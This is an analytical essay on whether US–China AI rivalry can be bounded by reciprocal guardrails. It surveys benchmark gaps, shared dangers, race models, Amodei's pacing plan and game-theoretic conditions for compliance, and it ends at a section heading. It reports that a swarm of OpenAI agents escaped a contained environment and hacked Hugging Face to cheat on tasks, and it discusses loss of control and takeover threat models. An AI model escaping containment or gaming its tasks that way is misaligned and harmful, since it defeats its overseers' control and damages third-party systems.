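# Whether Great-Power Competition in AI Can Be Bounded by Mutual Guardrails and Reciprocal Rules

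## The US–China AI rivalry and the meaning of guardrails

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the technology as a source of economic and military strength. They compete to build the best models, secure the chips that run them, put AI into their armed forces and sell it abroad. Officials in both countries also fear some of what AI could do, whoever builds it. Since 2021 American officials have used the word "guardrails" for limits that would keep the wider rivalry from turning into conflict, and since 2024 the two governments have talked, on and off, about the risks of AI in particular. Arms control has long faced the question of whether such rivals could sustain rules that each side keeps because the other does, and the same question now arises for AI.

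### What the two countries compete over

American companies lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single scale, found that every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

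By December 2026 the American lead looked large on one closely watched ranking. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, a score of 65. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth, according to the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Large Models Ahead Again?"). Part of the change came from Artificial Analysis revising its tests in late October; the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version.

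Other measures, by contrast, show a small gap. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Stanford University's AI Index, an American source, similarly put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).

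The size of the lead depends heavily on what one measures. 祁 thinks the revised ranking is fairer because it includes real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that the testers keep private, and so exposes differences that older tests hid. A government test of hacking ability fits that view. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American state institutes examined an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. One benchmark measured whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models. Rules about dangerous capabilities would depend on how models perform on hard tasks like this,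 so the wider gap is probably more relevant to guardrails.

China's AI strength is also spread across more developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. Any rule Beijing accepted would have to apply to all of them.

The second contest is over compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. The American company Nvidia held 92 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, according to *AI's Great Power Paradox*, a 2025 analysis from the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The American government restricts sales of the best chips to China. China also has leverage, because it processes about 90 percent of the world's rare-earth minerals, which the AI supply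 chain needs.

Military use is harder to compare, and there is no public ranking. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a June 2026 exchange among specialists, one contributor argued that the most genuine race between the two nations is in military applications, which are still largely unrealised. Both governments are looking at AI for cyber operations and at more autonomy in weapons.

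China has the better claim to lead in markets abroad. Its companies release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and ChinaFile's editors judged Chinese firms arguably ahead in industrial deployment and in adoption across the Global South. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The Trump administration wants as much of the world's AI as possible to consist of American models running on American hardware.

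The two leaderships also describe the race differently. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the legal scholar Werbach (2025) notes that the Trump administration subtitled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", while Xi Jinping, China's leader, has urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages". Werbach suggests that in a race with no visible end, it makes sense to seek an advantage and work on shared problems at the same time. A government that expects to win soon has more reason to put off the rules until it has won.

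Other powers matter less to this question for now because they have few frontier models to restrain. Three American companies hold essentially all of the top ten places in the Artificial Analysis ranking, and their closest competitors are Chinese. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. The European Union's cyber agency, for instance, waited until about the end of May 2026 for an invitation to use Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model from April. Werbach doubts that anyone can know whether the two-power arrangement will last, and a pact between two states would be much less useful if a third reached the same capabilities without joining it.

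### The dangers on record

Four dangers recur in what the two governments have said about AI, though the record is firmer for some than for others.

Common ground between the United States and China is strongest on military escalation, the risk that an AI system could start or widen a war before a person had time to stop it. At a summit in Lima in late 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed the need to keep human control over nuclear weapons.

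Misuse by non-state groups, such as terrorists or criminals, came up at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told an interviewer there that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get ahold of these models". China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would talk about AI but gave few details, so this is only the American account of the agenda. A contributor to ChinaFile thought biological weapons were a promising place to start, since neither government wants a private group to build one with a model's help.

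Anthropic's model Mythos made cyberattacks a higher priority for both governments. Anthropic announced that releasing the model to the public would be too destabilising for cybersecurity. Members of the Trump administration, which had opposed restrictions on AI developers, then began to say that some regulation might be prudent. Chinese officials said little in public and showed their concern mostly by asking for access to Mythos, which they did not get.

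The two countries agree least about loss of human control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions and people cannot rein them in. At the Washington summit of September 2026, Xi said that AI must develop under human control. President Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments nevertheless agreed at the summit to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to open a channel for serious incidents. Since that month, the Trump administration has officially used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean advanced AI. In most other writing, "superintelligence" has the narrower and more alarming meaning of AI far beyond human ability.

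Two states can fear the same uses of AI without sharing an interest in giving them up. Werbach observes that many dangerous uses of frontier AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, also have military or intelligence value. Each government would like to keep such tools from terrorists and from the other government, but neither is likely to give up its own.

### Rules between rivals

A guardrail is a rule that forbids or slows certain dangerous acts and leaves the rest of a competition unrestricted. A promise by the United States and China never to let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch would be a guardrail if both stayed free to build better AI in every other respect.

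Reciprocity means keeping a rule only if the other side keeps it, and responding to a breach in kind. For example, if the two governments agreed to report serious AI accidents to each other and one stopped reporting, the other would stop too.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe and prompt it to respond. Mythos is a fair example. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to it so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. A contributor to ChinaFile reported that the news raised concern in China about the country's cyber defences and gave new urgency to building comparable tools for attack.

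Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The classic example is counting missile silos in satellite photographs. Agreements on AI are difficult to verify in large part because a model is a file, which satellites cannot photograph.

Rules between rivals also differ in what they cover. Rules of conduct govern how a state uses what it has. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is one example, and a promise not to use AI against the other country's power grid would be another. Limits on quantity or capability restrict what a state may have, such as the number of advanced chips in its data centres or the strength of the models it trains. The United States and China have not agreed on any such limit for AI. Rules on exchanging information only oblige each side to tell the other something. An example is an incident channel, an agreed line through which one government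 warns another of a serious event involving its AI systems.

The more a rule restricts the competition itself, the harder it is to agree on. A cap on AI capability would limit what the two countries are competing over, and neither would trust it without extensive verification. Agreeing to warn each other about accidents would require far smaller concessions, but such a commitment would be easy to break, because a government could stay silent and the other might never find out.

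### The quarrel over the word

American officials introduced the term "guardrails" into the relationship with a modest meaning. When Biden met Xi by video in November 2021, he called for "common-sense guardrails" to keep the competition from turning into conflict and mentioned keeping lines of communication open, according to The White House's *Readout of President Biden's Virtual Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2021). In the American view, the competition would continue within those limits.

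Chinese officials understood guardrails differently. Foreign Minister Qin (2023) put this most plainly in *Foreign Minister Qin Gang Meets the Press*, a month after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. He said that what Washington called competition was an effort to contain and suppress China, and compared the United States to an Olympic runner who keeps trying to trip the athlete in the next lane. He took talk of guardrails to mean that China "should not respond in words or action when slandered or attacked". If the United States kept speeding down the wrong road, he added, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing".

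A rule that forbids sharp reactions but not the pressure that provokes them favours the side applying the pressure, so Qin had a serious point despite the rhetoric. A country facing tightening limits on the chips it can buy has reason to ask what it would be promising to tolerate. The complaint is much weaker against a rule that binds both sides in the same way, and Qin did not reject rules as such. At the same press conference, he called the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, which underpin relations between the two countries, the "genuine guardrails" for peace in the Taiwan Strait. The dispute was over who writes the rules and what they protect. By 2026, a Chinese scholar, in remarks that Peking University published, was praising the newest formula for the relationship because it "sets clear guardrails for managing frictions".

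That formula was "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which Trump and Xi agreed on at the Beijing summit in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the phrase one sentence and adds "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Most of the rest is about trade: a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry. The fact sheet does not mention Taiwan or AI.

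Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave the same words a much broader meaning. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), he described a stability in which cooperation is the mainstay, competition stays "within proper limits", differences remain manageable and both countries can expect peace. He said competition should not define the relationship. His "bottom line" was that both sides must abide by the three communiqués and respect each other's political systems, core interests and right to development. He presented Taiwan as the most important issue between them.

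In *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Liu writes that in Washington the phrase usually suggests lowering the risk of war between rivals. In Beijing, according to Liu, it also means that the United States should stop treating the relationship mainly as a strategic competition and should handle disputes within limits that China finds acceptable. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* likewise treats the phrase as a Chinese framing, as much about politics and economics as about the military balance. Clarke (2026) writes that the wording casts China as an equal of the United States, and that Beijing will arguably count the Trump administration's apparent acceptance of the phrase, if not its substance, as a win.

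Liu describes the result as a "mutually useful ambiguity". It may do little harm for aircraft orders, but AI is a harder case. A Chinese official could argue from Wang's list that American chip controls already violate strategic stability because they hold back China's development. An American official could answer that the controls are ordinary competition, and that strategic stability was meant only to make that competition safer. Negotiators discussing a cap on the power of AI models would face this disagreement before they reached any technical questions.

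## The case against a free race and against restraint alone

Reciprocal rules are worth pursuing mainly if the alternatives are bad. One alternative is for the United States and China to race without rules, and the other is for one of them to hold back whatever the other does. Several authors argue against one of these courses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes closest to arguing against both. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports that he wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The numbered argument below is reconstructed from all of these authors, and none of them puts it in this form.

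Against a race without rules:

1. Each side gives up some safety in order to move faster.
2. Each side hides its work, so neither knows how careful the other is.
3. Each side comes to fear that the other's lead will be decisive.
4. The race therefore tends towards an accident, or towards an attack meant to stop the other side from winning.

Against restraint that ignores the rivalry:

5. If one side holds back unconditionally, the lead passes to whoever does not.
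6. The restrained side then lacks the means to answer a breach.
7. People at home stop supporting restraint that looks like losing.
8. Restraint alone therefore does not last.

Even if every step is right, it does not follow that reciprocal rules would work, only that they deserve a try.

### Speed against safety

Researchers have used formal models to study why competitors would cut safety when an accident would hurt all of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early example by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster is. In the model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them raises the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also rises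 as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, built a related model in which a disaster harms everyone and each actor trades safety against its performance in the race. They solved it for cases where nobody knows the actors' capabilities, where each actor knows only its own, and where everyone knows everyone's. They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. A government describes such a race when it tells its public that a lead of a few months will determine the course of the century.

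The newest of these models, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), is about companies competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. As the number of firms grows, each one puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway. Dziuda, of the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, explained in the university's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if one comes, so it might as well stay in and hope to win.

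These models all assume that taking care slows an actor down and that coming first brings a large prize. They show that sensible actors could race into disaster under those conditions, but they cannot show that the conditions hold for the United States and China. The closest thing to direct support for states is an older observation about military technology. The draft paper *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites an argument that the riskiest time comes just after AI enables a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. Intense security competition gives states a reason to deploy before that period is over.

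In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Martin (2026), in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that OpenAI effectively lost control of its technology. The damage was small, but the incident is fair evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents. It is weaker evidence that competition was the cause, since a company with no rivals could have made the same mistake.

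### Secrecy, fear and pre-emption

The claim that racers hide their work has not fit AI companies well so far. Chinese developers give away many of their best models, and American companies publish a good deal about their models' risks. The claim fits a government project better. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect that a state racing to build superintelligence would work quickly, in secret and without public input. They also doubt that the project would stay secret, because a rival could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. The rival would then know that the project exists but not how safe it is, which may be the worst combination.

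*The Manhattan Trap* argues against proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence first. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Katzke and Futerman grant the two assumptions behind such plans, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that, if these assumptions hold, the race is self-defeating.

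A decisive advantage would have to arrive suddenly, before other states could catch up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to strike data centres and chip factories before the work was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. It would have few reasons to hold back. It might not grasp what is at stake, but then it is not racing, and nobody needs to outrun it. It might think it can still win, but then it is close behind, and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Good security does not help much either, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing research has more reason to attack.

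Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if no one attacked. First, methods of control are most likely to fail during the sudden leap in ability that would make a system decisive. Second, the few people in charge of a controlled system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which conflicts with the aim of a race to protect democracy.

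This is a strong reply only to those who accept both assumptions. A government that expects AI to bring large but gradual gains could compete hard for them without ever giving its rival a reason to strike. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

The evidence for pre-emption is also thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to AGI. Some strategists would even use this danger as a deterrent, with each side threatening the other with sabotage. Pre-emption is plausible in an extreme case, but no one has shown that the present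 competition is heading toward one.

### Whether racing buys security

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that racing does not make a country safer in other ways that might justify these risks. Abiri uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race, and finds it in both American and Chinese policy. The belief depends on the assumptions that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that regulation slows innovation a great deal, and that a faster country is a safer one.

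On the first point, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This evidence looked more convincing in 2025 than it does after the harder tests of late 2026. Neither side should rely on a gap that varies so much with the test.

Abiri argues that regulation does little to slow companies down, partly on the evidence that car makers responded to environmental standards by building better cars. Much of the research on the question also concerns environmental rules, and it is uncertain whether this evidence carries over to AI. It may well apply to incident reporting or security testing, but it is less likely to apply to a rule that keeps a company from training its next model for three months.

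His strongest point seems to be that some security risks cross borders. If deregulation makes it easier for a small group to build a biological weapon, the group may use it anywhere, so the country that deregulated is as exposed as its rival. Abiri calls the result "mutually assured deregulation," in which each country drops its safeguards because the other might, and both end up more vulnerable.

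If Abiri is right about how little some safety rules set a country back, a good part of AI safety needs no reciprocity. A country could require tests for biological misuse even if its rivals didn't, and it would be safer while losing almost nothing. The case against restraint alone therefore applies only to rules that significantly reduce speed or capability.

### Holding back alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He thinks Chinese projects would take safety risks that American companies try to avoid, and that if this didn't end in disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. An analysis sceptical of arms control from NIPP, an American national security think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in foundation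 models and the hardware to run them, and so gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up.

Katzke and Futerman, who want cooperation, illustrate why a careful government might still refuse to stop. In their example, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. They expect a Chinese system to lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which they regard as equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival will build, because 10 is less than 20. Both numbers are invented, but American restraint alone would not lower the 20 percent risk, whereas an agreement that China kept would.

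Slowing down does not necessarily give the lead to whoever keeps going. In the Chicago model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors slow down too because they feel less pressure. States could respond similarly, though a government would find it much harder to trust such a commitment from a military rival than a firm would from a competitor.

The size of the lead matters too. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and argues that this lead is large enough for it to slow down. As AI improves, more compute increasingly means faster research and more AI workers for the economy and, if needed, the armed forces. Parrack considers how the argument might fail: China might pool its compute when American companies could not, export controls might break down, or the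 United States might lose its lead by accident.

A country that stops training larger models can still answer a breach if it keeps its chips, engineers and cyber defences, because it can start training again. It is in trouble only if the other side gains a decisive advantage first, which depends on the detection lag, the time before anyone notices the cheating. That advantage would have to be much larger than a few places on a leaderboard. In Bauschard's example, China has a system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems cannot detect the attacks, counter them or recover from them.

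American politics in September 2026 provided a partial test of domestic support for restraint. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest American AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei publishing his essay on a Saturday. Resistance followed almost at once, and much of it was about China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with President Trump's posts about winning. AI stocks fell the same week. These reactions support the claim that restraint is politically fragile, at least among politicians and investors. However, Amodei had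 not proposed a moratorium, and critics attacked his plan as a gift to China even though it would have kept the American lead.

### One round of the game

A small example shows where much of the disagreement lies. Two governments each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain themselves or race. The table gives one government's payoffs, and the other faces the same ones.

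| | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 or 5 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains itself. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average. If racing alone yields 3, racing yields 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, on average. Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, which is true when *p* is above 50 percent, and the two choices are equal when *p* is exactly 50 percent.

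If racing alone is instead worth 5, racing has an expected value of 1 + 4*p*, compared with 4*p* for holding back. Racing is therefore better in a single round whatever *p* is, even for a government that is certain the other will hold back. Both governments reason this way and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back.

If the payoff from racing alone is 3, this is an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. If the payoff is 5, it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. For a payoff of *T*, restraint is at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least 1/(5 − *T*). When *T* is 2, a one-in-three chance is enough. When *T* is 4, the other side's restraint must be certain, and above 4 no probability is high enough.

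*T*, the payoff from racing alone, depends on how likely a government thinks victory is to turn into disaster. Suppose it values a safe victory at 6 and a disaster at 0, and the other payoffs stay as they are. Racing alone is worth 3 if it puts the chance of disaster at one in two, and 5 if it puts the chance at one in six. Two officials could therefore agree about China, verification and the value of a safe victory, and still disagree about whether to race because they disagree about how dangerous winning would be.

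Katzke and Futerman are at the far end of this range. Their illustration gives a side 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice once the other side is more than about 11 percent likely to hold back, which is why they believe verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. That conclusion depends mostly on the choice of 10. Other analyses start from the less hopeful game, including *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which Abraham, Kavner and Moon wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. Martin thinks the American labs see their situation in much the same way.

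The two governments may also value racing alone differently. If one values it at 5 and the other at 3, the second should expect the first to race, and its best reply is to race too. Restraint therefore fails for both if even one government thinks winning is safe. Trump has often dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, and this matters whatever Chinese leaders believe. Repeated play can change the result, because a government that races today may be worse off later.

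### Objections to the picture of a race

Some people reject the choice and hold that a large enough lead is the best protection. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules and norms, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage in compute. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects superintelligence to bring an advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. This view has some merit, because a country with a comfortable lead has room to be careful and more to offer in a negotiation.

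The problem with an overwhelming American lead is that to China it "could look like a closing window", as Bauschard writes. A lead is also a poor basis for a deal if the leader intends to make it permanent. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it in second place for good. A moderate lead probably makes the United States safer, but a decisive one would make it safer still only if the country survived the period in which its rivals could see that lead coming.

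Others doubt that there is a race at all, because there is no finish line. According to Werbach, the Biden administration thought a country could lead in AI but not necessarily win. Bauschard asks what a lead would consist of, since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots and more factories using AI. If they are right, a free race offers a smaller prize than its supporters think, and restraint becomes easier. But companies in an endless contest can cut corners on every release. There may also be a kind of finish line if AI systems begin to build their own successors, because a small lead could then grow quickly. Amodei says this process has begun across the industry and that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

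A related objection is that China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, so the United States is racing alone. Werbach's reading of Xi's call to "win advantages" supports this. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins as a narrative especially common among American policymakers and think tanks. If this objection is correct, an American crash programme could push China into a race it had not been running.

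Chinese developers do feel some of the pressure, however. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who expects AI to overtake his own specialist skills within a year. He keeps working on it because he believes other companies would build the same models without him, and he sees "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He also does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One researcher's post, mostly about companies, is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping intends. American planners would still be unwise to rely on China's present aims, because those could change faster than an agreement could.

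The last objection is that companies would go on racing under any deal between states. Martin points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in September to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that investors reward speed. AI investment could account for as much as 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown would also hurt the wider economy. But governments can bind companies by law, and Bueno de Mesquita said of the Chicago study that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Legal limits will work only if both countries have such laws and apply them to every serious developer.

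### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei's September essay was the most prominent attempt of 2026 to slow the race without giving up the American lead. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. The growing role of AI in building the next AI and the Hugging Face attack changed his mind about slowing down. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

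He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with attention to verification.

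In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei still describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

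His plan exposes a gap in the two-sided argument. Besides racing flat out or holding back whatever its rivals do, a country that is ahead can slow down by less than its lead. Bauschard explains that Amodei sets this limit because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over them. This may be a sensible way to gain time, but the amount of time depends on a lead that nobody can measure well, and it runs out as China catches up. China does not have this option while it is behind.

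David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and the plan's best-known opponent, argued in September that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, as *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports. That is true of any single company, and Anthropic has taken some steps alone. But the companies say they want a law because each fears the others would take advantage if it slowed down, and Sacks's argument does not address that concern. In the one-round example, being free to choose restraint does not make it a good choice for a player.

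VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks also called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. In October, he had made a more specific criticism of an Anthropic-written bill that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier system. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. This is a good objection to a fixed threshold, since training costs fall and small firms will eventually reach it. Congress could address this objection by raising the threshold.

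Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the plan from the opposite side. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and he wants regulation. But he does not want the industry to police itself, and he notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

Beijing's objection matters more for a reciprocal deal. In his September essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days. Chinese experts told Global Times, a state newspaper, that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate were trying to contain China. That is unfair to Amodei, who gives reasons for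 slowing down that have nothing to do with China. But his three-step plan combines talks with continued export controls and does not mention easing them in exchange for Chinese restraint. Chinese officials could reasonably see it as asking China to slow down while it is in second place.

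## When reciprocal rules hold

No court or police force will make two rival governments keep a rule on AI that they have signed. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, argues that such rules survive only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that each party expects to do better by complying than by cheating, given what it expects the other to do. A promise of mutual restraint is not self-enforcing in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, but it can be if the two sides expect to play again.

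### Punishment in later rounds

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma example, a government earns 5 by cheating alone, 4 if both comply, 1 if both cheat and 0 by complying alone. Now suppose the game repeats with no fixed end, and each government complies until it sees a breach, then cheats in every later round. Let *d* be the weight a government places on the next round compared with the present one, from 0 if it ignores the future to 1 if it values both equally.

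- Complying forever yields 4 + 4*d* + 4*d*² and so on, which adds up to 4/(1 − *d*).
- Cheating now yields 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − *d*) shows that compliance is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5 − 4*d*. So *d* must be at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 1), or 0.25.

The weight *d* multiplies patience by the chance of a next round. If a government values next year's payoffs at 90 percent of this year's, and sees a 70 percent chance that the contest will still be going on then, its *d* is 0.63. A leader who expects to lose office or go to war soon has a lower *d*.

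Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both sides cheat in it. The round before then has no cooperation left to protect, so they cheat there too, and the agreement unravels back to the start. This is one reason the dispute over whether the AI race has a finish line matters. A government that expects one particular model to settle the contest has little reason to fear punishment afterwards.

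Even two patient rivals may not cooperate. If each expects the other to cheat every time, each does best by cheating too, and mutual cheating can last forever, just as cooperation can. Morrow thinks treaties help mainly by settling expectations, because states that publicly ratify one tell each other how they intend to behave.

### Hidden and decisive breaches

If cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds instead of one, the cheater collects 5 in each of those rounds before the payoff drops to 1. The condition for compliance then becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.25.

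| Rounds before discovery | Lowest *d* at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.89 |

Monitors may instead have some chance, *q*, of catching a cheat in each round. A government then has reason to comply when *q* is at least (1 − *d*)/(3*d*). With a *d* of 0.9, it would comply if the chance of being caught were about 4 percent per round, while with a *d* of 0.5, the chance would have to be one in three. Monitoring can therefore be far from perfect and still sustain compliance if the parties care enough about the future.

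These numbers are probably too reassuring. By the same arithmetic, a government that valued each year at 90 percent of the one before would comply even if its cheating would take 13 years to discover, which is hard to believe of a real arms race. The example gives a cheat the same payoff of 5 in every hidden round, but the gains from secret weapons work accumulate, and after several years the cheat may have something the other side cannot match.

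Suppose a breach has a chance *w* of winning, after which the cheat earns 5 in every round because the loser cannot retaliate. Otherwise the other side finds out after one round and cooperation ends. Complying is then the better choice only if *d* × (1 − *w*) is at least 0.25. If a breach wins half the time, *d* must be at least 0.5. If it wins more than three times in four, no amount of patience is enough, because punishment is too unlikely to deter cheating. A victory worth more than 5 per round would make the condition stricter.

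Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that even a decisive new weapon need not rule out an agreement if the other side would see a breach as soon as it began. The victim would then respond just as soon, and at the same speed, as it would have without an agreement, so cheating would only restart the race that both sides had agreed to avoid. This seems right as long as restraint has not weakened the victim's ability to race.

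### Tit-for-tat and misread signals

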